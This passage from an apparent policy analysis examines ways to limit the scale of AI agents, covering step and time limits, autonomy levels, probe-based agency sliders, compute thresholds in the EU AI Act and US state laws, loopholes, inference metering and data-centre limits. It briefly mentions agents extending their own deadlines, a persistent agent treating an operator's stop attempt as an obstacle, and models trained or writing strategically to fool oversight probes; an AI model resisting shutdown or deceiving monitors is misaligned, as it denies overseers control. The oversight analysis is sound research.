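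Faster models also weaken a limit on hours. Anthropic offers a mode for one of its models that produces output 2.5 times as fast, so an agent using it could generate in ten permitted hours what used to take 25.

Counting steps avoids this problem, but steps vary in size. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) covers 27 agent sessions that lasted about 410 hours in total and included about 3,000 tool calls. That averages about one call every eight minutes, so the same work looks large when measured in hours and small when measured in steps. A step may also be anything from reading a file to running a script that changes a million records.

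Both limits are easy to reset if they apply per session. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a computer that starts a new coding session five times a day, with each session picking up whatever has changed since the last. Over five months, each of the roughly 750 sessions could stay under a limit that the whole operation far exceeds. Holloran does supervise the agents, reviewing their work before accepting it. A better rule would count from the last meaningful human decision instead of the start of the session.

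### How independently agents ran in 2026

Most runs are short, but a few are very long. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In the spring, *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, put the same percentile at 70 to 100 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7 it briefly passed 150 minutes and then settled near 90. The two sources may cover different users, so comparing them does not give a reliable growth rate.

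Research agents run for longer. Several of the 12 researchers and engineers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) reported typical runs of up to eight hours, followed by one or two hours of making sense of the results. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before finishing a first draft, without asking permission or receiving research advice.

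Some widely reported figures measure how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent runs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, so these figures describe capability and would be the wrong numbers to use in a limit on running time.

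People may still be supervising an agent during a long run. New Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action and should ask whether a person can step in. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agents, but its data support it, at least for programming. The conclusion may not hold for lending, because a bank may not find out for years that its agent rejected the wrong applicants, whereas software can be tested before anyone relies on it.

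### The argument for limiting autonomous operation

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, first published in March 2025, Osogami (2025) proposes regulation based on counting an agent's actions. Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, is worried about human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. Osogami argues that developers can exclude plainly dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, from what an agent may do. The remaining actions are harmless one at a time, and a few in a row are not much riskier. But harmless actions can add up to a dangerous situation, so nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions an agent has chosen to reach a goal are safe. Regulators don't know what that situation would look like and cannot observe the whole world to find it, but they can count actions.

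Under the simplest version of the rule, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, whatever the starting conditions. After *T* actions, it must stop or consult a person. Osogami compares this with training compute, where a good record for models at 10^24 FLOP might justify allowing 10^25. Each extension assumes only that a slightly longer sequence is not much more dangerous, and regulators need new evidence before allowing another extension.

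Osogami considers inference compute as an alternative and gives four reasons not to rely on it:

1. Researchers know less about how performance grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the growth varies with the task, the model and the method of reasoning.
2. Several parties can run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other. The extra attempts also make it likelier that one exploits a loophole and violates a critical constraint.
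3. It is unclear where a run ends, because an agent can store its results for itself or another agent to use later.
4. Agents that keep learning blur inference and training. After finding a good series of steps through a long search, an agent can retrain its model to produce them almost immediately.

These are good objections, but most of them also apply to counting steps. Parallel agents can each stay below *T*, and stored results let a new run continue an old one. Osogami proposes treating the connected actions of cooperating agents as one "action graph" and limiting its size, but admits to having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Learning also makes step counts less reliable, because once an agent has written a script that performs 1,000 actions, running the script may count as one action.

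Deciding which actions to count is also awkward. Osogami suggests that regulators might count only actions with tangible effects on the world and ignore internal reasoning. An agent could then plan for a week before acting, and only the action would count as a step. Yet Osogami argues against relying on training compute because advanced agents get much of their ability from reasoning during use. A step limit would therefore have to work alongside other rules, and Osogami presents it as a baseline for a broader framework.

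The evidence requirement is too strict if read literally. With 20 possible actions, there are about 10 trillion ten-action sequences. Nobody will test them all from every starting point, so a regulator would have to rely on a sample, which could easily miss a rare dangerous sequence.

Osogami also suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. An outside counter would be safer, because a limit should not depend on the memory of the agent it restricts. In three of the five research runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after software had automatically condensed its conversation, and it extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. These mistakes were small, and one agent noticed its mistake and withdrew the extra entry.

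A step limit makes the most sense for agents whose long chains of action could do serious damage, such as those with access to a power grid. It does little to address the other grounds for limiting scale. If a loan decision takes 12 steps, a limit of 50 steps never stops the agent, even if agents decide every loan in the country.

### Levels of autonomy

A regulator can also classify agents by how much they leave for people to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The lending examples below are illustrations.

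| Level | User's role | How a bank might use a lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A loan officer decides and asks the agent for summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | The officer and the agent divide the work, and the officer can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the officer's judgment along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent decides, but needs approval for loans above $50,000 |
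| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the officer can only read the logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, because a developer can make even a very capable agent ask permission before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. A bank could therefore keep its agent at autonomy level 4 while giving it access to far more money.

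"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of its behaviour, and would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or operating environment. To find the level, testers would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement until it reached a chosen success rate. This test suits an agent that cannot continue without an answer from its user. But an agent that normally consults its user would be rated level 5, the highest, if it could manage alone, so the test measures what an agent can do more than how its developer designed it to behave.

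The levels have seen some adoption. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort companies' internal agents by risk. But the vocabulary is not standard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a person calls on it, whereas in the scale above the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. A law that refers to "consultant-level agents" would need to specify which scale applies.

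Levels are more useful for choosing which decisions to count than for measuring total scale, because they aren't amounts that a regulator can add up across a country. For example, a rule might limit the share of loans that agents decide at level 4 or 5. Inspectors would still have to check that approval is more than a formality.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried to score autonomy without running the agent. They read the orchestration code, which connects a model to its tools and other agents, in ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two attributes, the agent's possible actions and its environment, determine its impact. The other three determine its oversight: how the code arranges interactions between agents, whether a person takes part,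 and whether anyone can see what the system is doing. For instance, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

Eight of the ten applications got the highest rating for actions, which means they could run arbitrary code, and seven were rated as never consulting the user. Overall agreement between raters was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.67 for the arrangement of interactions but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness for a regulator who wants to know what an agent can do.

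Reading an agent's code takes few resources and avoids the danger of testing a harmful agent, so it could be a good first check. But a regulator cannot tell from the code how the agent adapts in use or whether the person it consults pays attention. A deployer can also change a setting from "always ask" to "never ask" after the inspection, so the regulator would need to see the settings in actual use.

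### Measuring agency inside the model

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph, Harvard, September 2025) proposes measuring agency from a model's internal activity. It divides agency into three dimensions: preference rigidity (how consistently the system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking) and goal persistence (how it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles).

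As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to those numbers in order to detect some property. Chen and colleagues had used probes in 2024 to read and change a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph want to do the same for agency. For each dimension, one probe would read the current level and another would supply a direction *v* in which to push the model's internal state *h*:

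*h* ← *h* + α*v*

Software would adjust α, the strength of the push, until the reading matched a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders" and expect them to resist deception better than tests of a model's output, because a model can strategically change what it writes.

Besides hard ceilings, regulators could then set lower limits on agency in sensitive sectors. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for reliability. High persistence is debatable, because an agent that works around obstacles might treat an operator's attempt to stop it as another obstacle.

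Boddy and Joseph propose this method but report no experiment that validates it. They say that it still needs testing across domains and types of agent, and that their three dimensions may not be sufficient. Even if the probes worked, only someone with access to the model's internals, usually the developer, could use them. A developer could also train a model to give low readings without changing its behavior. Some agency also comes from outside the model. For example, Holloran's timer restarts the work five times a day, which creates persistence that no probe would detect.

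### Authority: money, data and irreversible actions

An agent's authority tracks control, power and irreversibility, and its tools are good evidence of how much authority it has. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) analysed 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Some only read data or help with reasoning, while "action" tools change something, such as by editing a file or sending money. Using download numbers as a proxy for use, Stein found that the share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

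Most of the action tools supported medium-stakes work, but Stein found fast growth in tools for financial transactions and tracked them in a trial with British financial authorities. Such monitoring can warn a regulator early, but it cannot show whether anyone used a tool after downloading it, and it misses tools that a bank builds privately. For those, a regulator would need the bank's permission settings and payment records.

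Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones. Anthropic assessed each action separately, but a sequence of reversible actions can have a permanent result. For example, a bank can reverse a wrongly rejected mortgage application in its database, but by then someone else may have bought the house.

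Deployers can get around narrow limits on authority. A retailer's agent that may refund no more than $50 at a time can issue ten refunds to the same customer, and at 100,000 refunds a day, the retailer's agents could pay out $5 million. If a bank removes an agent's payment tool but leaves it a browser, the agent may still be able to pay through a website. One agent can also read confidential data and pass it to another that is allowed to send messages. A regulator should therefore add up what all of a deployer's agents can do together.

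### People affected and the share of decisions

Consent and fairness concern the people an agent affects, so a gate based on these grounds should count those people. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users, but a user count doesn't measure how many people are affected, since one user may be tidying private notes while another runs an agent that assesses 100,000 tenants. Deployers usually know whom their agents deal with directly. They know less about indirect effects, such as those on a rejected applicant's family, and a regulator would need surveys to measure these.

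A deployer can lower the number of people it reports as affected by counting accounts instead of people, or by leaving out applicants whom an agent screened before a person made the final decision. The total also doesn't reflect how seriously each person is affected. An agent that tells a million people when their parcel will arrive needs less scrutiny than one that helps decide 10,000 custody cases. To judge fairness, the regulator would also need to know which groups bear the errors and lost income, since the total can stay the same while the harm shifts to people less able to complain.

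The share of a sector's decisions made by agents tracks their power and shows whether people who refuse to deal with them still have an alternative. A sector regulator is best placed to calculate this share, because a single bank, for example, doesn't know its competitors' numbers. The share is harder to game by splitting or merging agents, since a loan decision counts once however many agents work on it.

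The agents' share of activity depends on whether the regulator counts decisions or money. Suppose agents decide on 900 loans of $2,000 each and people decide on 100 loans of $42,000 each. Agents have made 90% of the decisions but controlled 30% of the money. A limit on each company's share can also overlook dependence on a common supplier. If ten banks each have a tenth of the market and all use the same model, no bank looks dominant, but the whole market depends on that model. A regulator worried about power or correlated failures should also calculate each model's share.

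The easiest way around a limit on agents' share of decisions is to have an employee click "approve" and call the decision human. To detect this, an inspector could check how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the agent, or send them files with deliberate errors. The share can also understate growth. If cheap automated lending doubles the number of loans, agents can decide twice as many while their share stays the same, so anyone worried about the total number of errors also needs an absolute count.

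The share of decisions agents make is a poor substitute for the share of paid hours they replace when measuring how much work they have taken over. Agents might decide 80% of loan applications but save only 30% of loan officers' time if they take the easy ones. Payroll records would be a better measure, although a bank could make the loss of paid hours look larger or smaller than it is by moving the remaining work to a contractor.

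### Matching grounds to measures

| Ground | Measure that fits best | What a gate for lending agents might count |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | People affected and the alternatives they have | Applicants whom agents assess, and the share who could get a human decision on equal terms |
| Work | Share of an occupation's paid hours | Hours of loan officers' work that agents have replaced, including contractors' hours |
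| Control | Decisions per reviewer, and steps since the last meaningful human check | Decisions at level 4 or 5 for each trained reviewer |
| Power | Share of decisions and money, by company and by model | The largest share of loans, by number and by value, that depends on one company or one model |
| Fairness | People affected, by group | Wrongful rejections and lost income in each group |
| Irreversibility | Authority over actions that nobody can undo, and remaining human capacity | Loans that agents can refuse or call in without review, and staff who could take over within a week |

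## Compute thresholds and compute budgets

Governments already include compute in their laws, but they count only the compute used to train a model, not the compute used to run it. Compute appeals to regulators because they can count it, detect it and restrict access to it. A FLOP is the same operation in every laboratory, so an official can compare two developers' totals without understanding either model. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test.

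In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain the choice to base thresholds on compute by citing scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to perform better when trained with more compute. They consider thresholds a simple but imprecise way to identify models that deserve closer attention.

A large training run is also hard to hide. A developer with 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, would need about 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw 70 megawatts the whole time. A government that monitors chips and cloud services can deny the developer either of them, or a grid connection. Inference needs similar chips, but a company can spread them over many small sites, so inference compute, which matters most to scale, is harder to detect and block.

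### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra safety duties. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets this threshold.

The Commission can also put a smaller model in this class because of its capabilities or impact. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, included reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This threshold resembles a scale trigger, but crossing it only adds safety duties, and the developer may keep adding users.

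California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations. All three count later fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted Californian text. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

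The other two states' thresholds do not apply yet. New York's governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the New York State Senate bill (2026) sets a start date of 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July with what the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as the first state AI law to require independent auditors. The Illinois details below come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

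| Law | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments of internal use |
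| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Most duties start 1 January 2027, the framework and audit in 2028 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers |

None of these laws limits how many copies of a model may run. New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This is technically a precondition for operating, but developers can meet it by filing a form and paying a fee. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Other breaches carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

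California's law touches on scale only where it requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The act does not define "extensively", so each developer decides when its use is large enough to need a review. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends required transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a reasonable defence of these laws as a source of the information that a later limit on scale would need.

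### How many models the thresholds catch

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none known to exceed 10^26. The research group Epoch AI later counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Many of these models' compute figures are estimates based on the number of chips, the length of training or even test scores, because developers often do not publish how much compute they used.

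The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's trend projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* referred to only a handful after Illinois passed its law in the summer of 2026, so the number would have to rise very quickly that autumn to match the projection. For the European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

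Growth in the number of models above a compute threshold is weak evidence of how many agents are running. One popular model may run as millions of copies, while ten others above the same threshold have hardly any users.

### The dispute over the European figure

The EU threshold dates from 2023, and by mid-2025 many people wanted to change it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

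The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) found that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though dozens of models were about to exceed the threshold. The figure was unchanged in the July text.

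Two aims of the threshold now conflict. Singling out the few companies at the frontier requires raising it as more developers pass it, while catching every model with a certain dangerous ability requires lowering it, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that the compute needed falls roughly threefold per year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026, far below the present threshold.

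By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These are also good criteria for a limit on scale, and a limit based on the number of agents would do badly on both.

### Converting compute into agents

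A regulator who wants to know what a given amount of compute means for scale can convert it into running agents. A model uses roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token, since many large models use only some of them at a time. The calculation below assumes that

- the model has 100 billion active parameters,
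- each agent produces 50 tokens a second,
- it does so day and night, all year, and
- reading its input costs nothing.

Each agent then uses 2 × 100 billion × 50 = 10^13 FLOP a second. That is about 8.6 × 10^17 FLOP a day, or 3.15 × 10^20 a year. The 10^26 FLOP that brings a model under the American laws could therefore run about 317,000 agents for a year. At 1,800 hours per job, they would work as many hours as 1.5 million full-time employees, although an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

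The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes only one of them.

| Assumption changed | Agents that 10^26 FLOP can run for a year |
|---|---|
| None | 317,000 |
| 10 billion active parameters | 3.2 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 32,000 |
| The model works only 26% of the time, as in Blahunka's overnight coding run | 1.2 million |
| The agent reads 20 tokens for every token it writes, at full cost | 15,000 |

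The top of the plausible range is therefore about 200 times the bottom, so a legislature should not write "300,000 agents" into a law and expect a compute budget to enforce it. The last row matters a lot because agents spend much of their time reading files and messages. Providers can avoid some of this computation by storing and reusing earlier results (caching), but how much they avoid depends on the task.

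The conversion also shows how quickly a developer could deploy a new model at scale. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example supply 2 × 10^19 useful FLOP a second. If they ran the finished model as efficiently as they trained it, they could run 2 million agents at once from the day training ended. Real inference is often less efficient, but the order of magnitude agrees with an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who expected that a developer could run "millions" of copies on its training chips. A rule that applies during training places no further requirements on those copies once the developer has filed its reports.

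### More compute per task

The number of agents also depends on how much compute each one uses per task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what happens if developers improve performance by increasing this inference compute. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so the 2 million agents become the equivalent of 20,000. Ord thinks this would reduce the initial impact of a powerful new model, and might make the first human-level systems more expensive than the people they could replace.

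But the same change undermines training thresholds. Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute has an effective compute of 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP. It would perform about as well as a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, although its training compute is only a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones.

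Extra inference does not help with every task. It helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many methods stop helping beyond a certain point. Ord wrote in early 2025, when reports suggested that larger training runs had stopped bringing worthwhile gains. Developers have since trained several models above 10^26 FLOP, so training compute has continued to grow alongside inference. This growth weakens the forecast of an "end of an era" for training, but not the argument that a threshold misses what happens after training.

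Ord doubts that lawmakers could simply add inference compute to the threshold. Current rules regulate dangerous objects, whereas a combined threshold would depend on how someone uses the object. The same model would be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. This dependence on use seriously complicates a capability rule, but it is the purpose of a scale rule.

Another gap appears when a developer uses inference during training, for example by training the next model on answers that an earlier model produced after long reasoning. The American state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but their definitions do not mention the compute used to generate training data with another model.

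### Four ways around a training threshold

Extra inference is one of four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos examine. Each gives a developer a better model without a matching increase in the compute that counts toward the legal threshold.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | About a 2% gain in performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
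| Reusing an existing model to teach a new one | Saves up to a factor of 10 in training compute | Adjust the new model's total for the saving |
| Expanding a smaller model instead of starting again | Saves 20% to 76% | Adjust the total for the saving |
| Using more inference than is efficient | 100 to 1,000 times more inference saves about a factor of 100 in training. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1 million times more saves a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 | Take inference into account |

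Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP by having it imitate a larger one. If imitation cut the compute needed by a factor of 10, the repaired rule would count the training as 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the American laws would apply. The factor is hard to choose. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their estimates come from experiments not designed for this purpose, and a developer whose duties depend on the factor would have a strong incentive to argue for a smaller one.

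They wrote about the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and the EU's act. They also proposed a way to close the fine-tuning loophole, which the state laws have closed more completely by counting all fine-tuning compute.

Imitation, which engineers call distillation, also affects scale because it often produces a small model that keeps much of the larger one's ability in a particular task. Small models need less compute to run. In the earlier table, cutting the active parameters from 100 billion to 10 billion allowed ten times as many agents. A developer can therefore stay below the threshold and deploy a much larger fleet. Closing every loophole would give lawmakers a better estimate of what each model can do, but it would still not limit the model's use.

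### Controls on inference

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, asks how regulators could address inference. Ansari reviews the EU's act, the revoked American order and the emerging British code, and finds that all three base duties on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. The paper does not cover the state laws, which come somewhat closer to regulating inference because they require large developers to report on the risks of internal use. However, they do not set a threshold for inference compute either.

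The paper then rates 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. A mechanism gets the best rating if a major provider already sells or uses the technology behind it.

| Ansari's rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Commercial technology exists (15) | Token counts, separate counts for reasoning and stored computations, tracking of service regions, customer identification, signed tool calls, evaluation reports, source logs, visible reasoning, access licences, output filters, limits on location, rate limits, permissions for agents' actions, isolated environments for tools, off-switches |
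| Two to three years away (2) | Classifying work by which parts of a model it activates, and secure hardware that confirms what it ran |
| Five to ten years away (2) | Cryptographic proof that a certain model produced an output, and a hardware-backed certificate for every output |
| Speculative (1) | Monitoring energy and cost per request |

Three of the mechanisms in the first row would be enough for a simple limit on scale. Providers already count the tokens in every request because they charge for them, identify the account that made the request, and restrict how fast each account can send more. Anthropic's published limits in May 2026, for example, ran from 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier to 4,000 for Tier 4. A regulator could build on these systems by giving a bank a yearly allowance of tokens and requiring the provider to stop serving the bank's lending agents when the allowance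 runs out.

A token allowance, unlike one set in FLOP, would not need an estimate of active parameters, which many developers keep secret. Token counts also reveal less about customers than logs of what the agents wrote. But a better model may settle a loan with fewer tokens, so the same allowance would cover more loans after each upgrade. Current rate limits also apply to only one customer of one provider, so limiting a whole sector would require adding up every bank's accounts across all providers.

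Ansari's good ratings also depend on who is trying to get around the control. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against a user with few resources, but 17 fail against a deployer with the resources of a state, and the other three, including rate limits, help only in part. Most ordinary banks have far fewer resources than a state, but a bank can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its parameters) and run it on its own chips, where no provider would count the tokens.

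The ratings are one researcher's judgment. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating, which is fair support for the general picture but not for every entry. The paper shows that the technology for metering commercial agents exists, but legislators have not yet required anyone to use it for this purpose.

### Dividing compute between customers and research

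A different approach is to regulate what developers do with the compute they have. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes this to slow the development of dangerous AI. In its main example, a frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the agents that do the research.

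Auditors could rarely separate safety research from research that improves a model, since much of it does both. Publication is meant to solve this problem, because a company that used the 25% set aside for safety to improve its models would pay for all the work but share the benefit with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with about 5% for safety and raise the share if the arrangement worked. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders, because they could otherwise get their customers to do the research for them.

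The same organisation suggests a simpler emergency version in which all compute goes to outside customers. This amounts to a pause on capability, since any chip not serving a customer would have to sit idle. It also considers barring developers from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after its training ends, and limiting each company's estimated risk. It considers the risk limit ideal, but that would depend on assessors whom companies could pressure and governments could misuse. A fixed percentage is cruder, so favouritism is easier to spot.

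The 70% rule has two opposite effects on efforts to limit scale. Suppose a developer has 10^27 FLOP to use in a year and now gives 30% of it to customers. Under the earlier assumptions, that share runs about 950,000 agents, and a 70% share would run 2.2 million. The developer would probably cut prices to sell the extra capacity, and the cheaper agents would spread to more occupations sooner. Anyone who wanted a limit to protect loan officers or order clerks would think this made things worse.

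Inside the company, however, the rule caps how many agents may work on making AI more capable, the use that most worries the AI Futures Project. The remaining 5% could run at most about 159,000 agents, and fewer if the company also used some of it for training.

Conversely, if a government limited agents in banks and call centres, developers could use the freed chips for training and research. They would also lose revenue, which might slow them down, so the net effect is hard to predict. A government that wanted both to limit agents and to slow research could replace the 70% minimum with a 5% maximum on capability research and let the rest of the compute stand idle. That would slow research just as much without encouraging companies to deploy more agents. It would also cost the companies more, which is presumably why the original proposal lets them earn money from the compute.

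The two aims do not always conflict. The AI Futures Project mentions in a footnote that slower progress would give people time to find economic solutions to job losses. For example, a customer-service agent that stays at its present ability for two more years cannot take over the harder cases during that time. But the easy cases may be most of the work, and the proposal does not slow their transfer to agents.

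### A treaty that limits training

National rules may push development abroad, so some people want an international limit. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned about human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the European threshold, which triggers documentation requirements, not a ban. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI applications.

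This would limit capability far more strictly than any current law, but it would have little effect on scale. Companies that could no longer train stronger models would have more reason to use existing ones in every activity where they were good enough. Goemans and colleagues' examples of inference gains suggest that deployers could also get more out of old models by running them for longer or in groups.

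The AI Futures Project also supports an international agreement, and says one way to enforce it is to alter data centres so that their chips can run models but not train them. It estimates that if the United States halted alone, China would catch up in about a year, whereas an agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time. It warns that a long agreement would leave large stocks of chips outside capability research, and that progress could be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

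Data centres that can run models but not train them would fully satisfy a treaty on capability, but they would be close to the worst outcome for someone worried about the spread of agents. A treaty could address both concerns by also limiting total inference. Governments would then have to agree on how many agents each country may run, which is harder to negotiate because it affects ordinary businesses, not just a few laboratories.

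### Data-centre moratoria and power limits

A government can also limit compute for training, internal deployment and service to customers all at once by refusing to approve new data centres or by restricting their electricity. It does not need to know anything about the models to do this, and inspectors can check electricity use by reading a meter.

The number of agents such a limit allows again depends on assumptions. If a chip with its cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts and does 10^14 useful FLOP a second when running a model, it can support ten of the agents from the earlier calculation. A 100-megawatt data centre could then run about 714,000 agents. If better software and chips tripled the useful work per watt every year, the same data centre could run 6.4 million agents two years later. A regulator who wanted to hold the number constant would have to cut the permitted power by two thirds each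 year, and the data centre's owners would understandably object.

A moratorium on construction is looser still, because it does not restrict existing data centres. Owners can replace old chips with better ones or switch buildings from other computing to AI. Construction can also move abroad. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed cautiously in 2022, and meanwhile neighbouring Johor in Malaysia became a major location for them. Inference is especially easy to move because, as Ord notes, it can run in many places, whereas training benefits greatly from having its chips in one. A limit on sites above 100 megawatts would therefore restrict training more than it restricts agents. Hardware that cannot run without a licence would be a more direct control.

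If data centres cannot expand, scarce compute also goes to whoever pays most, regardless of how they use it. A hospital might lose an agent that checks prescriptions while an advertising company keeps its own. Large companies with long contracts would be more likely to keep their access than small ones, which is a poor result for anyone who wants to limit agents because of concerns about concentrated power. Local objections to noise, water use or electricity prices may be good reasons for a moratorium, but they are separate from the ethical grounds for limiting agents.

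The greatest weakness of a total limit is that some of the most consequential decisions need very little compute. Suppose an agent with 100 billion active parameters processes 10,000 tokens to decide a loan application. Each decision would take 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Ten million applications, enough for all the lending in a medium-sized country, would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the American training threshold. The 100-megawatt data centre could process them all in 47 minutes, or in a little over three days if each application took 100 times as many tokens.

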